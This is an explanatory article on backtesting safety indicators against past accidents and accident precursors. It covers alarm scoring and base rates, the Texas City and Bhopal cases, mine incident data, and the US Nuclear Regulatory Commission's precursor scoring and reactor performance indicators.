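# Testing Safety Indicators Against Past Accidents and Accident Precursors

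## What it means to test an indicator against past accidents

A safety indicator is a quantity that the operator of a hazardous system measures during use to tell whether the system is still as safe as people assumed when it went into service. Typical examples are leaks at a refinery, unplanned shutdowns at a reactor and hard braking in a fleet of cars. An indicator is useful if it changes before harm occurs. The most direct way to check this is to work out what the indicator read before past accidents and compare that with its readings in periods when nothing went wrong. This is called retrospective validation, or a backtest when analysts recompute the past readings and score them.

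### The safety case and its assumptions

In many industries, safety indicators are tied to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until decommissioning. It is usually structured as a tree, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024). A claim such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe" sits at the top, narrower claims support it, and test results and other evidence sit at the bottom. The evidence is mixed with assumptions about how the system will behave and where it will operate.

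Those assumptions can stop holding. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the runway while taxiing. Suppose the operator lets it stray a little further from the centreline to get more aircraft through. Nothing bad happens, so the new limit seems safe, and later someone loosens another limit. The system now runs at a higher risk than anyone approved, and the lack of accidents hides it. Safety engineers call this practical drift. AI systems add other difficulties. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and that when a company builds on someone else's model, that model may change without notice.

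So operators attach indicators to the claims and assumptions. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold that bears on a particular claim in the safety case. Denney and Pai also specify the exposure over which to count events. For their taxiing aircraft, one indicator is no more than one sideways runway departure in a million taxi operations. Measuring that rate would take an operator a long time, so Denney and Pai also set lower-level indicators, such as how often the vision system fails to disengage when it should. Under the UL 4600 definition, a claim has failed when its indicator crosses the threshold. But Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can also fail while its indicator stays on the right side of the threshold. That possibility is the main reason to test indicators against accidents.

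### Three questions inside "would it have moved?"

*Did the reading change?* On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found in its 2007 report that at 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep while the control system displayed 7.9 feet. The displayed level fell as the tower filled, and the backup high-level alarm never went off.

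Testing an indicator against a past accident includes checking whether its reading crossed the threshold. A reading can change a good deal without crossing it, particularly if someone has moved the threshold. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes such a case at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before its catastrophic release of methyl isocyanate in 1984. The plant had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, most likely to save money. It then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed any chance of an early warning from rising temperatures.

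Testing an indicator against a past accident includes asking whether anyone would have had reason and time to act on it. Two years before the Bhopal release, auditors reported inoperable alarms, leaking valves and bad pressure gauges. Union Carbide had plenty of time to act but did not follow up to make sure that the plant fixed them. In other cases, there is too little time to act. For automated vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds and keeping the cars out of certain areas to grounding the fleet or retraining the software. These responses need very different amounts of notice.

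With good data, an analyst can usually determine whether a reading changed and whether it crossed the threshold. Whether anyone would have acted on it is a judgement about people, and the analyst makes it already knowing the outcome. Hindsight bias (the tendency to find a known outcome more foreseeable than it was) makes the analyst more likely to conclude that someone would have acted.

### Scoring alarms against accidents

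Once the threshold is fixed, each period of operation, such as one month at one site, falls into one of four cells, depending on whether there was an alarm and whether there was an accident. "Alarm" means the indicator crossed its threshold during that period, and "accident" means an accident followed within some agreed time.

| | Accident followed | No accident followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | a (hit) | b (false alarm) |
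| **No alarm** | c (miss) | d (correct silence) |

Weather forecasters have used this table since the nineteenth century, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, sets out the standard measures:

- hit rate = a / (a + c), the share of accidents that had an alarm before them
- false alarm rate = b / (b + d), the share of uneventful periods that had an alarm
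- precision = a / (a + b), the share of alarms that an accident followed

Lead time is the date of the accident minus the date of the alarm, so calculating it requires dates as well as counts, and it exists only for hits. The false alarm *ratio*, b / (a + b), is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*. The ratio is one minus the precision, and it can be very high even when the rate is tiny.

The share of periods that an indicator got right is nearly worthless as a summary of its performance on rare events. Stephenson gives the example of Sergeant John Finley, who in the 1880s issued 2,803 yes-or-no tornado forecasts for regions of the United States and announced that 96.6% were correct. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's forecasts had some skill. He caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%, with a false alarm rate of only 2.6%.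 But he forecast tornadoes 100 times, so his precision was 28%.

Accidents in well-run industries are a good deal rarer than Finley's tornadoes. Here is an invented example. An operator has records for 1,000 site-months, and an accident followed 5 of them. The indicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which sounds respectable. It catches 4 of the 5 accidents. It also goes off in 10% of the 995 uneventful months, which is about 100 false alarms. Precision is therefore 4 / (4 + 99.5), or just under 4%. The general formula, with H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and p for the base rate (the share of periods that an accident follows), is

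precision = H × p / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

and with p at 0.5% the second term in the denominator swamps the first. To make half the alarms genuine without losing any hits, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.4%.

The invented indicator can still be useful. An alarm raises the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 3.9%, nearly eightfold, and in a month without an alarm the chance is only about 0.1%. The operator has to respond to about 26 alarms for each accident that had a warning. That may be worthwhile if each response is an afternoon's inspection, but probably not if it means shutting the plant. The forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, makes the same point about fog at airports, where a large number of false alarms may be justified if a miss has serious enough consequences.

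### Why analysts add precursors

If an indicator rose before four of five past accidents, its measured hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. To get more data without waiting for more accidents, analysts add accident precursors, which are events or conditions that form part of a path to an accident, whether or not the accident followed. Corcoran's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a precursor as a situation with some of the ingredients of something worse. One of its examples is a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant while the workers happened to be at lunch. This was a near miss, which the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats as a particularly severe precursor, though definitions vary.

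Corcoran estimates, from what he calls anecdotal experience, that near misses are about ten times as frequent as accidents. At that ratio, five accidents would come with about fifty near misses. If an indicator rose before 40 of those 50, the interval for the share of near misses it precedes would be roughly 66% to 90%, which is narrow enough to be worth debating.

Testing an indicator against near misses assumes that near misses and accidents share causes. If they don't, an indicator can predict near misses very well and be unrelated to accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury. His original data no longer exist, so no one can check them. Corcoran holds that, as a general rule, the causes are the same. Wright, in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, compared causal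 patterns on the railways and found "qualified support" for this view. Others deny that reducing minor incidents reduces serious ones in proportion.

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used data on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether lesser incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. The data included 668 fatal years, counting each year in which a mine had a death. Each of the four types of lesser incident predicted deaths when tested alone. Each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a fatal year. But larger mines have more incidents of every type, and that figure fell to 1.37 when Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other incident types. With the same controls, each additional injury that led to lost workdays, or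 milder reportable injury, was associated with only about 1% higher odds, and these effects were no longer statistically significant. Reportable events that injured nobody still had a small effect, with 2% higher odds for each additional event.

Mines that went on to have a fatal year also had more incidents per hour worked, so size does not fully explain the link between lesser incidents and deaths. Their rate of no-injury events was 1.21 per 200,000 hours, against 0.18 at other mines. Some lesser incidents therefore help predict deaths, but an analyst who counts them all alike will mostly be measuring the size of the mine. It also remains unproven that minor incidents and deaths share causes, because a badly run mine could have more of both through separate failures.

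Texas City shows that an indicator's usefulness depends on which lesser events it counts. The refinery had a very low personal injury rate, which CSB judged a misleading indicator of the risk of fires and explosions. In the years before the disaster, the same stack that caused it had eight serious releases of flammable material, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, investigated them. Unlike most of the everyday injuries, those releases were precursors to the explosion.

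### What one accident can show

After a disaster there is often only one case to go on, but one can be enough to expose an indicator that gave no warning. The Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before the explosion that killed 15 people, which is enough to refute the claim that a low injury rate means a refinery is safe from explosions. Ratiu and colleagues make this a standing check, using a monitor that trips whenever a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. How much a single miss matters depends on what people had claimed for the indicator. An indicator with a true hit rate of 80% will miss one accident in five, so one miss is not very surprising, but it would be a good reason to doubt a claimed hit rate of 99%.

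The accident gives much less support to an indicator that rose beforehand. It adds one to cell a but leaves b and d empty, so the false alarm rate can't be calculated. The hit rate isn't enough by itself, because an alarm that is always on has a perfect one. How the analyst found the indicator also matters. Leveson writes that warning signs always precede a major accident, though people may recognise them only in hindsight. If an investigator searches 100 unrelated data series, each of which is over its threshold 10% of the time, about ten will have been over it just before the accident by chance.

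### The steps of a test

1. **Fix the definition.** The analyst writes down the metric, the threshold, the exposure and how soon an accident must follow an alarm to count, before looking at the outcomes. These choices matter more than one might expect. When Yorio and Moore tried gaps shorter than a year between incidents and deaths, every effect vanished, because most mines had nothing to report in most months. They also tried several ways of grouping lost working days and picked the final groups after seeing the effects. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but a threshold chosen that way needs a fresh set of accidents to score it on.

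2. **Choose the events.** A rule such as "every release above this size between these dates" is better than a list of famous disasters. If there are too few accidents, precursors go in here, with an argument for why they share causes with the accidents. Leveson notes one limit that no rule removes: incident reports cover only events that have already occurred, so a new route to disaster will not be among them.

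3. **Recover the data.** The readings should be as-of data, meaning the figures as they stood at the time, without later corrections.

4. **Choose the comparison periods.** Uneventful periods are easy to lose, because nobody files a report about them. The federal database of mine accidents has no entry at all for a mine that reported no incidents in a year, and Yorio and Moore had to add those years back from employment records. Sampling can mislead too. If the operator in the invented example had compared the 5 accident months with only 5 quiet ones, the expected count would be 4 hits and half a false alarm, for an apparent precision of 89%. The hit rate and the false alarm rate survive this kind of sampling, but the precision has to be worked out again from the real base rate.

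5. **Score.** The analyst fills in all four cells, gives the rates with their uncertainty, and reports the lead times. An alarm that came too late for anyone to act on belongs in cell c, with the misses.

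## How US nuclear regulators score near-accidents

An analyst who wants to test an indicator against precursors needs a list of them, preferably one that someone else compiled by a fixed rule. Such a list exists for US nuclear power and goes back to 1969. It comes from the Accident Sequence Precursor program at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors. NRC analysts read the plants' incident reports, identify the precursors to core damage (overheating that wrecks the reactor's fuel), and estimate how likely each one was to lead to core damage. An analyst can use these scores to check whether an indicator rose before the serious precursors in particular.

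### The first survey

In 1975 the NRC finished the Reactor Safety Study, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. Such an assessment lists the ways an accident could start, such as a loss of outside electricity, and multiplies the chances that each safety system then fails. It misses any sequence that nobody thought to list. In 1978 a review group recommended that the NRC apply the same kind of calculation to real precursors as they occurred (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). The group did so partly because it worried that the study's list of sequences was incomplete, according to Coyne's *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (2024). The NRC set up a program to do this in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

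Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. An event qualified if it disabled a function that the plant would need to stop an accident, weakened more than one such function, or was itself an unusual occurrence that could start an accident. They then estimated the chance that each precursor would have led to severe core damage, which was at least 1 in 1,000 for 52 of them.

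### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the normal feedwater supply failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted.

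The same kind of valve had stuck open on September 24, 1977, at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers found a badly corroded reactor lid in 2002. The plant was of the same make, and its operators also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak and closed it off before any damage occurred.

*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo from the NRC's research director, ranks the 52 worst events of the survey. The Three Mile Island accident is first, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama is second. The Davis-Besse valve is 44th, though one would hope to see it near the top of a list of precursors. A relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor on March 29, 1978, is 50th. That happened the day after the reactor first started up and almost exactly a year before the accident.

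Analysts who already knew about Three Mile Island still gave low scores to the two events that most resembled it. This is probably partly because the scores came from models of equipment failure, while at Three Mile Island the operators throttled back equipment that was working. Minogue writes that risk models could predict the general course of the accident but did not represent this kind of operator error well.

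Minogue's table also allows a crude backtest, using the number of these 52 events at a single reactor as the indicator and two as the threshold. By the day of the accident, nine reactors had crossed the threshold, including Three Mile Island's second reactor. The indicator would have produced one hit and eight false alarms, and Davis-Besse had the highest count, with four events. Nobody could have used this indicator at the time, because the scores did not exist until 1982.

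### The industry's objection

Minarick and Kukielka also added up the precursors' scores and divided by the total reactor-years of US operation. This gave 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that would be one accident every two to six years.

A review team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. The team objected that the accident models did not match the equipment in real plants, that Minarick and Kukielka had given operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the failures they had picked were irrelevant.

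Some of this was evidently fair, since the NRC's contractors later lowered the estimate by about a quarter after considering the reviews. But INPO's team also took credit for the improvements that plants made after Three Mile Island, so its result describes the improved plants. It made even those plants look safer than they were by counting reactor-years into 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982. Dividing the original estimate by thirty gives at most 0.15 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, half the average of about 0.3 that Minogue took from the plant risk studies published by then.

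Minogue thought the precursor estimate and the risk studies were roughly consistent if one left out the three largest events, which were Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. Leaving them out is reasonable only if the fixes for those three had worked, which he assumed. Three Mile Island alone supplied about half of the total. William Cottrell, who directed the centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that did the survey, asked in his preface whether the frequency of such an accident in early 1979 was once in 4 years or once in 100. He reckoned roughly that the estimate could have been two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

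Minogue considered the program most reliable for identifying the worst events and least reliable for estimating the overall frequency of core damage. Estimates for later steps in the chain from first fault to core damage depend more on extrapolation. Even estimates for early steps could be unreliable, since the survey based its failure rate for auxiliary feedwater, a backup system for removing heat, on just eight events. An analyst testing an indicator mostly needs the ranking of events, though the Davis-Besse valve in 44th place is a reason not to trust it too much.

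### From an incident report to a score

Federal law requires plants to report any departure from the terms of their licence, and any failure or degradation of a safety function, in documents called licensee event reports. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute because the NRC has inspectors permanently at each site and the penalties are severe. This makes the reports a much better source of events than a voluntary scheme, where the number of reports depends on people's willingness to write them.

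NRC staff first screen the reports against qualitative criteria. The reports that remain need a risk calculation, and often one already exists. When inspectors find a lapse at a plant, the NRC rates its seriousness by colour, and the precursor program adopts that rating where it can. Otherwise, the program's analysts run their own calculation on a computer model of the plant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, they do this when something disrupted the plant while it was running, when several outages overlapped, or when inspectors found no lapse to rate.

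The score comes in two forms. The first is for initiating events, such as an automatic shutdown or a loss of outside power:

conditional core damage probability (CCDP) = the chance of core damage, given the initiating event and the failures that came with it

Suppose a plant loses outside power, and the core will be damaged only if both emergency diesel generators fail and the operators then fail to restore power in time. Each generator fails 3% of the time, independently of the other, and the operators fail 10% of the time. If both generators started normally that day, the analyst still uses the 3% failure rate for each, so the score is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 9×10⁻⁵ (9 in 100,000). If one of them failed, the analyst sets its failure probability to 1, and the score rises to 0.03 × 0.1, or 3×10⁻³ (3 in 1,000).

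The second form is for degraded conditions, where equipment was broken or weakened but nothing happened that required it:

increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) = extra core damage frequency × exposure time

Suppose a faulty pump adds 2×10⁻⁵ per year to the plant's core damage frequency, and it stays faulty for 92 days. ΔCDP is then 2×10⁻⁵ × 92/365, or about 5×10⁻⁶. If the staff had found the fault after two weeks, ΔCDP would have been about 8×10⁻⁷, too low for the fault to count as a precursor.

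A short exposure time can therefore give an alarming failure a low score. In June 1980, some control rods at Browns Ferry did not insert fully when operators shut the reactor down. Minogue reports that the event scored only about 3×10⁻⁴, mainly because little time had passed since the last successful shutdown, and it was not on the list of the period's worst events. He still considered it an important precursor because it concerned the reliability of the shutdown system.

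Overlapping outages, which the NRC calls windowed events, need their own calculation. In the invented plant, losing one generator for a month is tolerable because the other is available. If the second is also out for three days of that month, the plant has no emergency power during those days, and adding two separate scores would miss most of the risk. Analysts therefore search earlier reports for anything else that was out of service at the time. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives an example from the first unit at South Texas Project, which had reported several outages of its chilled-water and emergency cooling equipment. Analysts had already evaluated these when they learned that a relief valve had also been out of service, and they then assessed the combination.

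The NRC attaches labels to ranges of the score:

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Label in the precursor program | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁶ | not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ and above | significant precursor | Red |

When analysts adopt an inspection finding, its colour is the official result. Seven of the ten precursors in 2024 are listed as "White" instead of being given a number, so for these the published list gives only a tenfold range. That is enough to sort events into bins but too coarse to rank them within a bin.

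### What the program found in 2024

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed 24, and Hunter lists ten precursors. One of the ten, a failed diesel generator test at Waterford in Louisiana, came from an inspection finding, not a licensee report. Two others are the same generator failure at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, counted once for each of the plant's two reactors. Treating those two as independent tests of an indicator would overstate the evidence.

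From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten years of the program. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The result of a backtest therefore depends heavily on whether it weights events by number or by risk. An indicator that rose before the other 72 events but missed those two would have a hit rate of 97% by number and about 35% by risk.

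Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate of precursors, and takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. This is weak evidence because there were so few events. If there had been 29 precursors in the first five years and 45 in the second five, an increase of more than half, a simple comparison of the two periods would still not have been significant at the usual level. The ten-year trend for diesel generators is also not significant, even though they were involved in 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, which ties the highest three-year count in the program's history.

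Sattison warns against inferring trends in risk from the program's reports, because the selection rules and models have changed so often. The 10⁻⁶ cut-off, first applied to the events of 1987, reduced that year's count from 63 to 33. The low total for the past decade may well reflect safer plants, but an analyst would have to rescore the old events by current rules to be sure.

The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. The same day, it reported in the Federal Register (2026) that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence. Those criteria include any score of 10⁻³ or more, so the year had no significant precursor.

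### How an event gets its label

On March 21, 2024, a transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically, and half of the plant's safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. NRC analysts scored the event at 6×10⁻⁶. On July 24, South Texas Project's first unit lost outside power, which they scored at 4×10⁻⁶. Only the South Texas event counts as a precursor, even though the Waterford event scored higher.

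The threshold for counting an initiating event as a precursor varies from plant to plant. Analysts calculate the score a plant would get if it permanently lost both its feedwater and its condenser, the normal route for removing heat, while all its safety equipment was working. If that score is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the plant's threshold. At Waterford it is 1.8×10⁻⁵. This rule keeps routine shutdowns off the list, as intended, but it also sets a higher threshold for plants that are more vulnerable to this kind of upset. An initiating event at Waterford with a score of 6×10⁻⁶ would not count as a precursor, but a degraded condition with the same score would, because the threshold for degraded conditions is 10⁻⁶ at every plant.

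A backtest should ignore the label and apply one cut-off to the scores. That requires including the events that analysts scored and then rejected, which Hunter lists in an appendix with the reasons for rejecting them.

Labels and scores can also change after publication. The annual report for 2023 listed two precursors at Sequoyah in Tennessee, one for each reactor, because a diesel generator had failed and inspectors had made a preliminary finding against the plant. The NRC later decided that no lapse by the plant had caused the failure and dropped the finding, which left the event without a score. Analysts then did their own calculation, which gave 1×10⁻⁵ for the first reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the second, so both stayed on the list with new scores.

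Revisions can also take an event off the list. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1999) describes a 1998 event that fell below the threshold after the plant's owner commented on the analysis. In an extreme case of delay, analysts skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up on newer ones, and did not finish scoring the skipped events until 1997.

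When precursor scores serve only as the outcomes that an indicator should have predicted, the final revised scores are the best ones to use. But if the indicator itself uses precursor scores, the backtest needs the scores as they stood at the time, before later revisions. An indicator that uses inspection findings has another problem, because about half of the past decade's precursors came from such findings. The analyst would partly be testing the indicator against itself.

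### What the models leave out

The program scores only core damage, so a low score can mean either that an event was harmless or that the model cannot represent the harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has criticised plant risk studies for the same narrow focus, because the used fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious health hazard. A leak that drained a storage pool without affecting the reactor would get no score, however dangerous it was.

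Fire is a more awkward gap, because the second-worst event in the first survey was a fire. Coyne reports that the NRC maintains 67 plant models, which together cover every operating US reactor. All 67 include high winds and earthquakes, but only 23 include fire. When analysts scored a 2025 generator fault at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, their model left out fires and internal flooding. They judged that adding them would not have changed the conclusion, which may be right for that fault, but they did not calculate the effect.

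In earlier years, analysts left many events unscored. For 1990, they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or had too little information about. A backtest that treated the 28 as the complete list would count any alarm the indicator gave before one of those 53 events as false. The number of such events fell as the models improved, and by 1997 there were none.

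Precursors can also be used to check the risk models. Travers found that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1997 involved starting events or conditions that the plants' own risk studies did not include, the kind of gap that worried the review group in 1978. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes a way to test whether two failures are independent, as risk models often assume and as the invented example did with its diesel generators. If precursors in which both fail together occur more often than the model predicts, the assumption is wrong and the real risk is higher.

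### Adding up the scores

It is tempting to go from the scores to an accident rate, as the first survey did, by adding up all the scores and dividing by reactor-years:

estimated core damage frequency = sum of the scores / reactor-years

But this can count the same risk twice. In another invented fleet, with 1,000 reactor-years of operation, each plant loses outside power once every 25 years on average, its single backup supply is out of service 1% of the time, and core damage follows whenever the two coincide. The true frequency of core damage is 0.04 × 0.01, or 4×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which gives 0.4 expected accidents across the fleet.

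The fleet has about 40 losses of outside power. As a precursor, each scores 0.01, because that is the chance that the backup was out, and together they add up to 0.4. The backup supplies are also out for a total of 10 years, during which outside power would be lost at a rate of 0.04 per year, so these outages add another 0.4. The total is 0.8, twice the right answer, because the analyst has counted the same possible accident under both the power loss and the backup outage. Any actual accident adds a score of 1, which on average brings the total to three times the right answer. The first survey included Three Mile Island in this way, along with the lesser events.

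Statisticians have worked on better ways to use precursor data, and the National Academy of Engineering cites Bier (1993) and Cooke and Goossens (1990) on estimating the chance of an accident given a precursor. In the NRC's response, Travers acknowledges the double counting and notes that the models omit some accident scenarios, which biases the sum the other way. He therefore treats the sum of scores per reactor-year as an index, suitable for comparisons to the nearest power of ten.

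From 1992 to 1998 the index averaged 1.2×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, about a fifth of the average core damage frequency in the plants' own risk studies. Travers considered the two consistent at that level of precision, but did not think the index could be used to verify the studies. The index also varied widely from year to year. It fell by a factor of 65, from 3.0×10⁻⁵ in 1994 to 4.6×10⁻⁷ in 1997, then rose to 5.8×10⁻⁶ in 1998. The safety of the fleet can hardly have changed that much in four years. Most of the variation comes from whether one or two high-scoring events occurred in a given year.

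## Tests of reactor performance indicators, and what they showed at Davis-Besse

The NRC can score a precursor only after it has happened. To notice a plant's decline earlier, the agency also tracks performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns in the past year. A 1989 test compared such indicators with equipment failures, a 1999 test compared them with the NRC's ratings of plants, and a later test compared them with precursors. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the lid of the reactor, even though the plant's official indicators had all been green.

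### Brookhaven's unavailability indicator

In the 1980s the NRC counted safety system failures, occasions when a whole safety system could not have done its job. These are rare because most safety systems have two or more trains, parallel sets of pumps and valves that back each other up. One train can be broken for weeks without the system failing. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory wanted an indicator that would respond to the loss of a single train. Boccio, Vesely and colleagues tested one on about 25 plant-years of operating records in *Validation of Risk-Based Performance Indicators* (1989).

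The indicator estimates a system's unavailability, which is the chance that it would not work when needed. For each quarter, the analyst adds up the hours that each train was down for testing, maintenance or repair, then divides by the number of trains and by the hours the reactor was running. Boccio and colleagues smoothed this figure over the last three quarters that had any downtime, and then calculated

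system unavailability = (average train unavailability)ⁿ, where n is the number of trains

Their goal for auxiliary feedwater, the backup system for removing heat, was 5% unavailability per train. At that level, all three trains in a three-train system would be unavailable at once 0.05³ of the time, or about an hour a year. The formula assumes that trains fail independently. Boccio and colleagues warn that the shared causes of failure it leaves out could dominate at the plants with the lowest readings.

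The analyst also has to allow for failures that nobody noticed at the time. A pump that fails its monthly test could have broken at any time since the previous one. Boccio and colleagues assumed that it had been broken for half the interval, so a pump that then took 10 hours to repair would count as down for about 370 hours. Without this estimate, they argued, a failure would count no more than planned maintenance that took as long as the repair, and plants might cut back on maintenance to improve their readings.

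Under a November 2001 guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, plants were to report these estimated hours as a comment and leave them out of the official indicator's calculation. The same pump would then count as down for 10 hours. A backtest covering periods before and after the change would show an improvement that didn't happen.

Boccio and colleagues supported their indicator with theory, correlations and case studies. In theory, a measure based on trains should respond sooner, because trains go out of service far more often than whole systems fail. Earlier simulations had confirmed this, but with idealised data, and Boccio and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet proved it with real plant records.

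The first correlation compared seven plants' average auxiliary feedwater unavailability over about three years with the number of times the whole system had failed in eight years. Plants with higher unavailability had more failures, with 95% confidence in the better-fitting of two versions of the calculation. But there were only three failures, at two plants. Two of the failures, in December 1980 and January 1982, happened before those plants' unavailability records began. The result suggests that some plants are persistently less reliable than others, but it doesn't show that the indicator rises before a failure.

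They also tested whether unavailability rose beforehand. At eight plants, they correlated quarterly unavailability with five indicators that the NRC already used, both in the same quarter and with gaps of one to four quarters. They found little or no correlation. The 20 tests of whether unavailability correlated with later safety system failures had significance levels from 0.09 to 0.86. None was below 0.05, although 20 tests on pure noise would produce one such result on average.

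This isn't good evidence against the indicator either. Auxiliary feedwater failed about once in 20 years at a typical plant, or once in 80 quarters, so there were almost no failures for the unavailability figures to correlate with. Boccio and colleagues gave the same explanation and recommended other statistical methods. They still concluded that the indicator detects trends faster than a count of system failures does, which the simulations support but the plant data do not.

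The researchers chose the five plants for the case studies knowing what had happened at each. The most impressive result was at Plant 2. Its auxiliary feedwater reading was well above the threshold from the second quarter of 1983 until an unplanned shutdown in the second quarter of 1985. Problems with auxiliary feedwater largely caused the shutdown, and the reading fell afterwards. Because the reading had been high for about two years, apparently since the plant's record began, it didn't indicate when the failure would come. But it did point to the right system, and two years would have been ample time to overhaul the pumps.

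Plant 1 also had a long unplanned shutdown, starting in the second quarter of 1986. Its auxiliary feedwater reading rose slightly beforehand but stayed well below the threshold. It crossed the threshold only after the plant restarted in 1987, possibly because staff were doing more testing and maintenance. This looks like a miss followed by a false alarm, though the miss shouldn't count if the shutdown was unrelated to feedwater. A separate indicator of ineffective maintenance, covering pumps and valves in nine systems, had been above its warning level for about a year before the shutdown. However, an analyst who already knows about a shutdown is more likely to find an indicator that rose beforehand when there are two to choose from.

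The other three plants had no major unplanned shutdowns. At one of them, unavailability rose about a hundredfold over two years and then fell again, so treating a rising trend as a warning would have produced a false alarm.

Plant 2, which Boccio and colleagues do not name, was probably Davis-Besse. They date one of its auxiliary feedwater failures to June 9, 1985, the day Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater.

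### Seventeen reactors and their ratings

In January 1999, NRC staff proposed a new system for supervising nuclear plants, the Reactor Oversight Process, which the agency adopted in April 2000. Plants report their indicators every quarter, and each reading gets a colour. A plant with a green reading gets only routine inspections, a white reading can lead to extra ones, and a yellow reading requires the NRC to act. A red reading means that the plant has lost an unacceptable amount of its safety margin.

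Before the change, NRC staff worked out how the new indicators would have behaved at 17 reactors in earlier years. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the manual that explains the system, groups the reactors by the ratings they already had:

| Rating | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Superior | Callaway, Vogtle 1 and 2 |
| Average | Davis-Besse, Point Beach 1 and 2, Three Mile Island 1 |
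| Trending (getting worse) | Hope Creek, Cooper, D.C. Cook 1 and 2 |
| Watch list | Millstone 1, 2 and 3, Maine Yankee, Indian Point 3, Crystal River |

The staff asked seven questions. Did the indicators as a set separate the four groups? How well did each indicator separate them on its own? Did readings worsen in steps, or jump straight from green to red? Did they worsen before the NRC's senior managers took action against a plant? Did they worsen before precursors? Did the set resemble the one the consulting firm Arthur Andersen had chosen for the managers' meetings? Would slightly stricter thresholds identify more of the poor plants?

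The indicators generally separated the superior plants from the poor ones but were less effective for plants in the middle. Safety system failures and unplanned power changes matched the ratings best. Some plants had poor ratings because of design faults or other problems that no indicator covered, and the staff expected inspectors to find those. NEI had made a similar comparison of 16 plants and reached a similar conclusion, based mostly on the same two indicators.

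Telling the best plants from the worst is easier than spotting a plant that is starting to decline, which will often still have an average rating. The question about precursors was the closest to a test against accidents. The manual doesn't answer it, but refers readers to a 1999 paper for the details.

The larger problem with this test is that it was circular. It measured how well the indicators agreed with ratings from the NRC's senior managers, who had already seen much of the same information. According to the NRC, the managers based the watch list on inspections, operating events and performance data. The performance data overlapped with the indicators, since the agency had been collecting counts of safety system failures for years.

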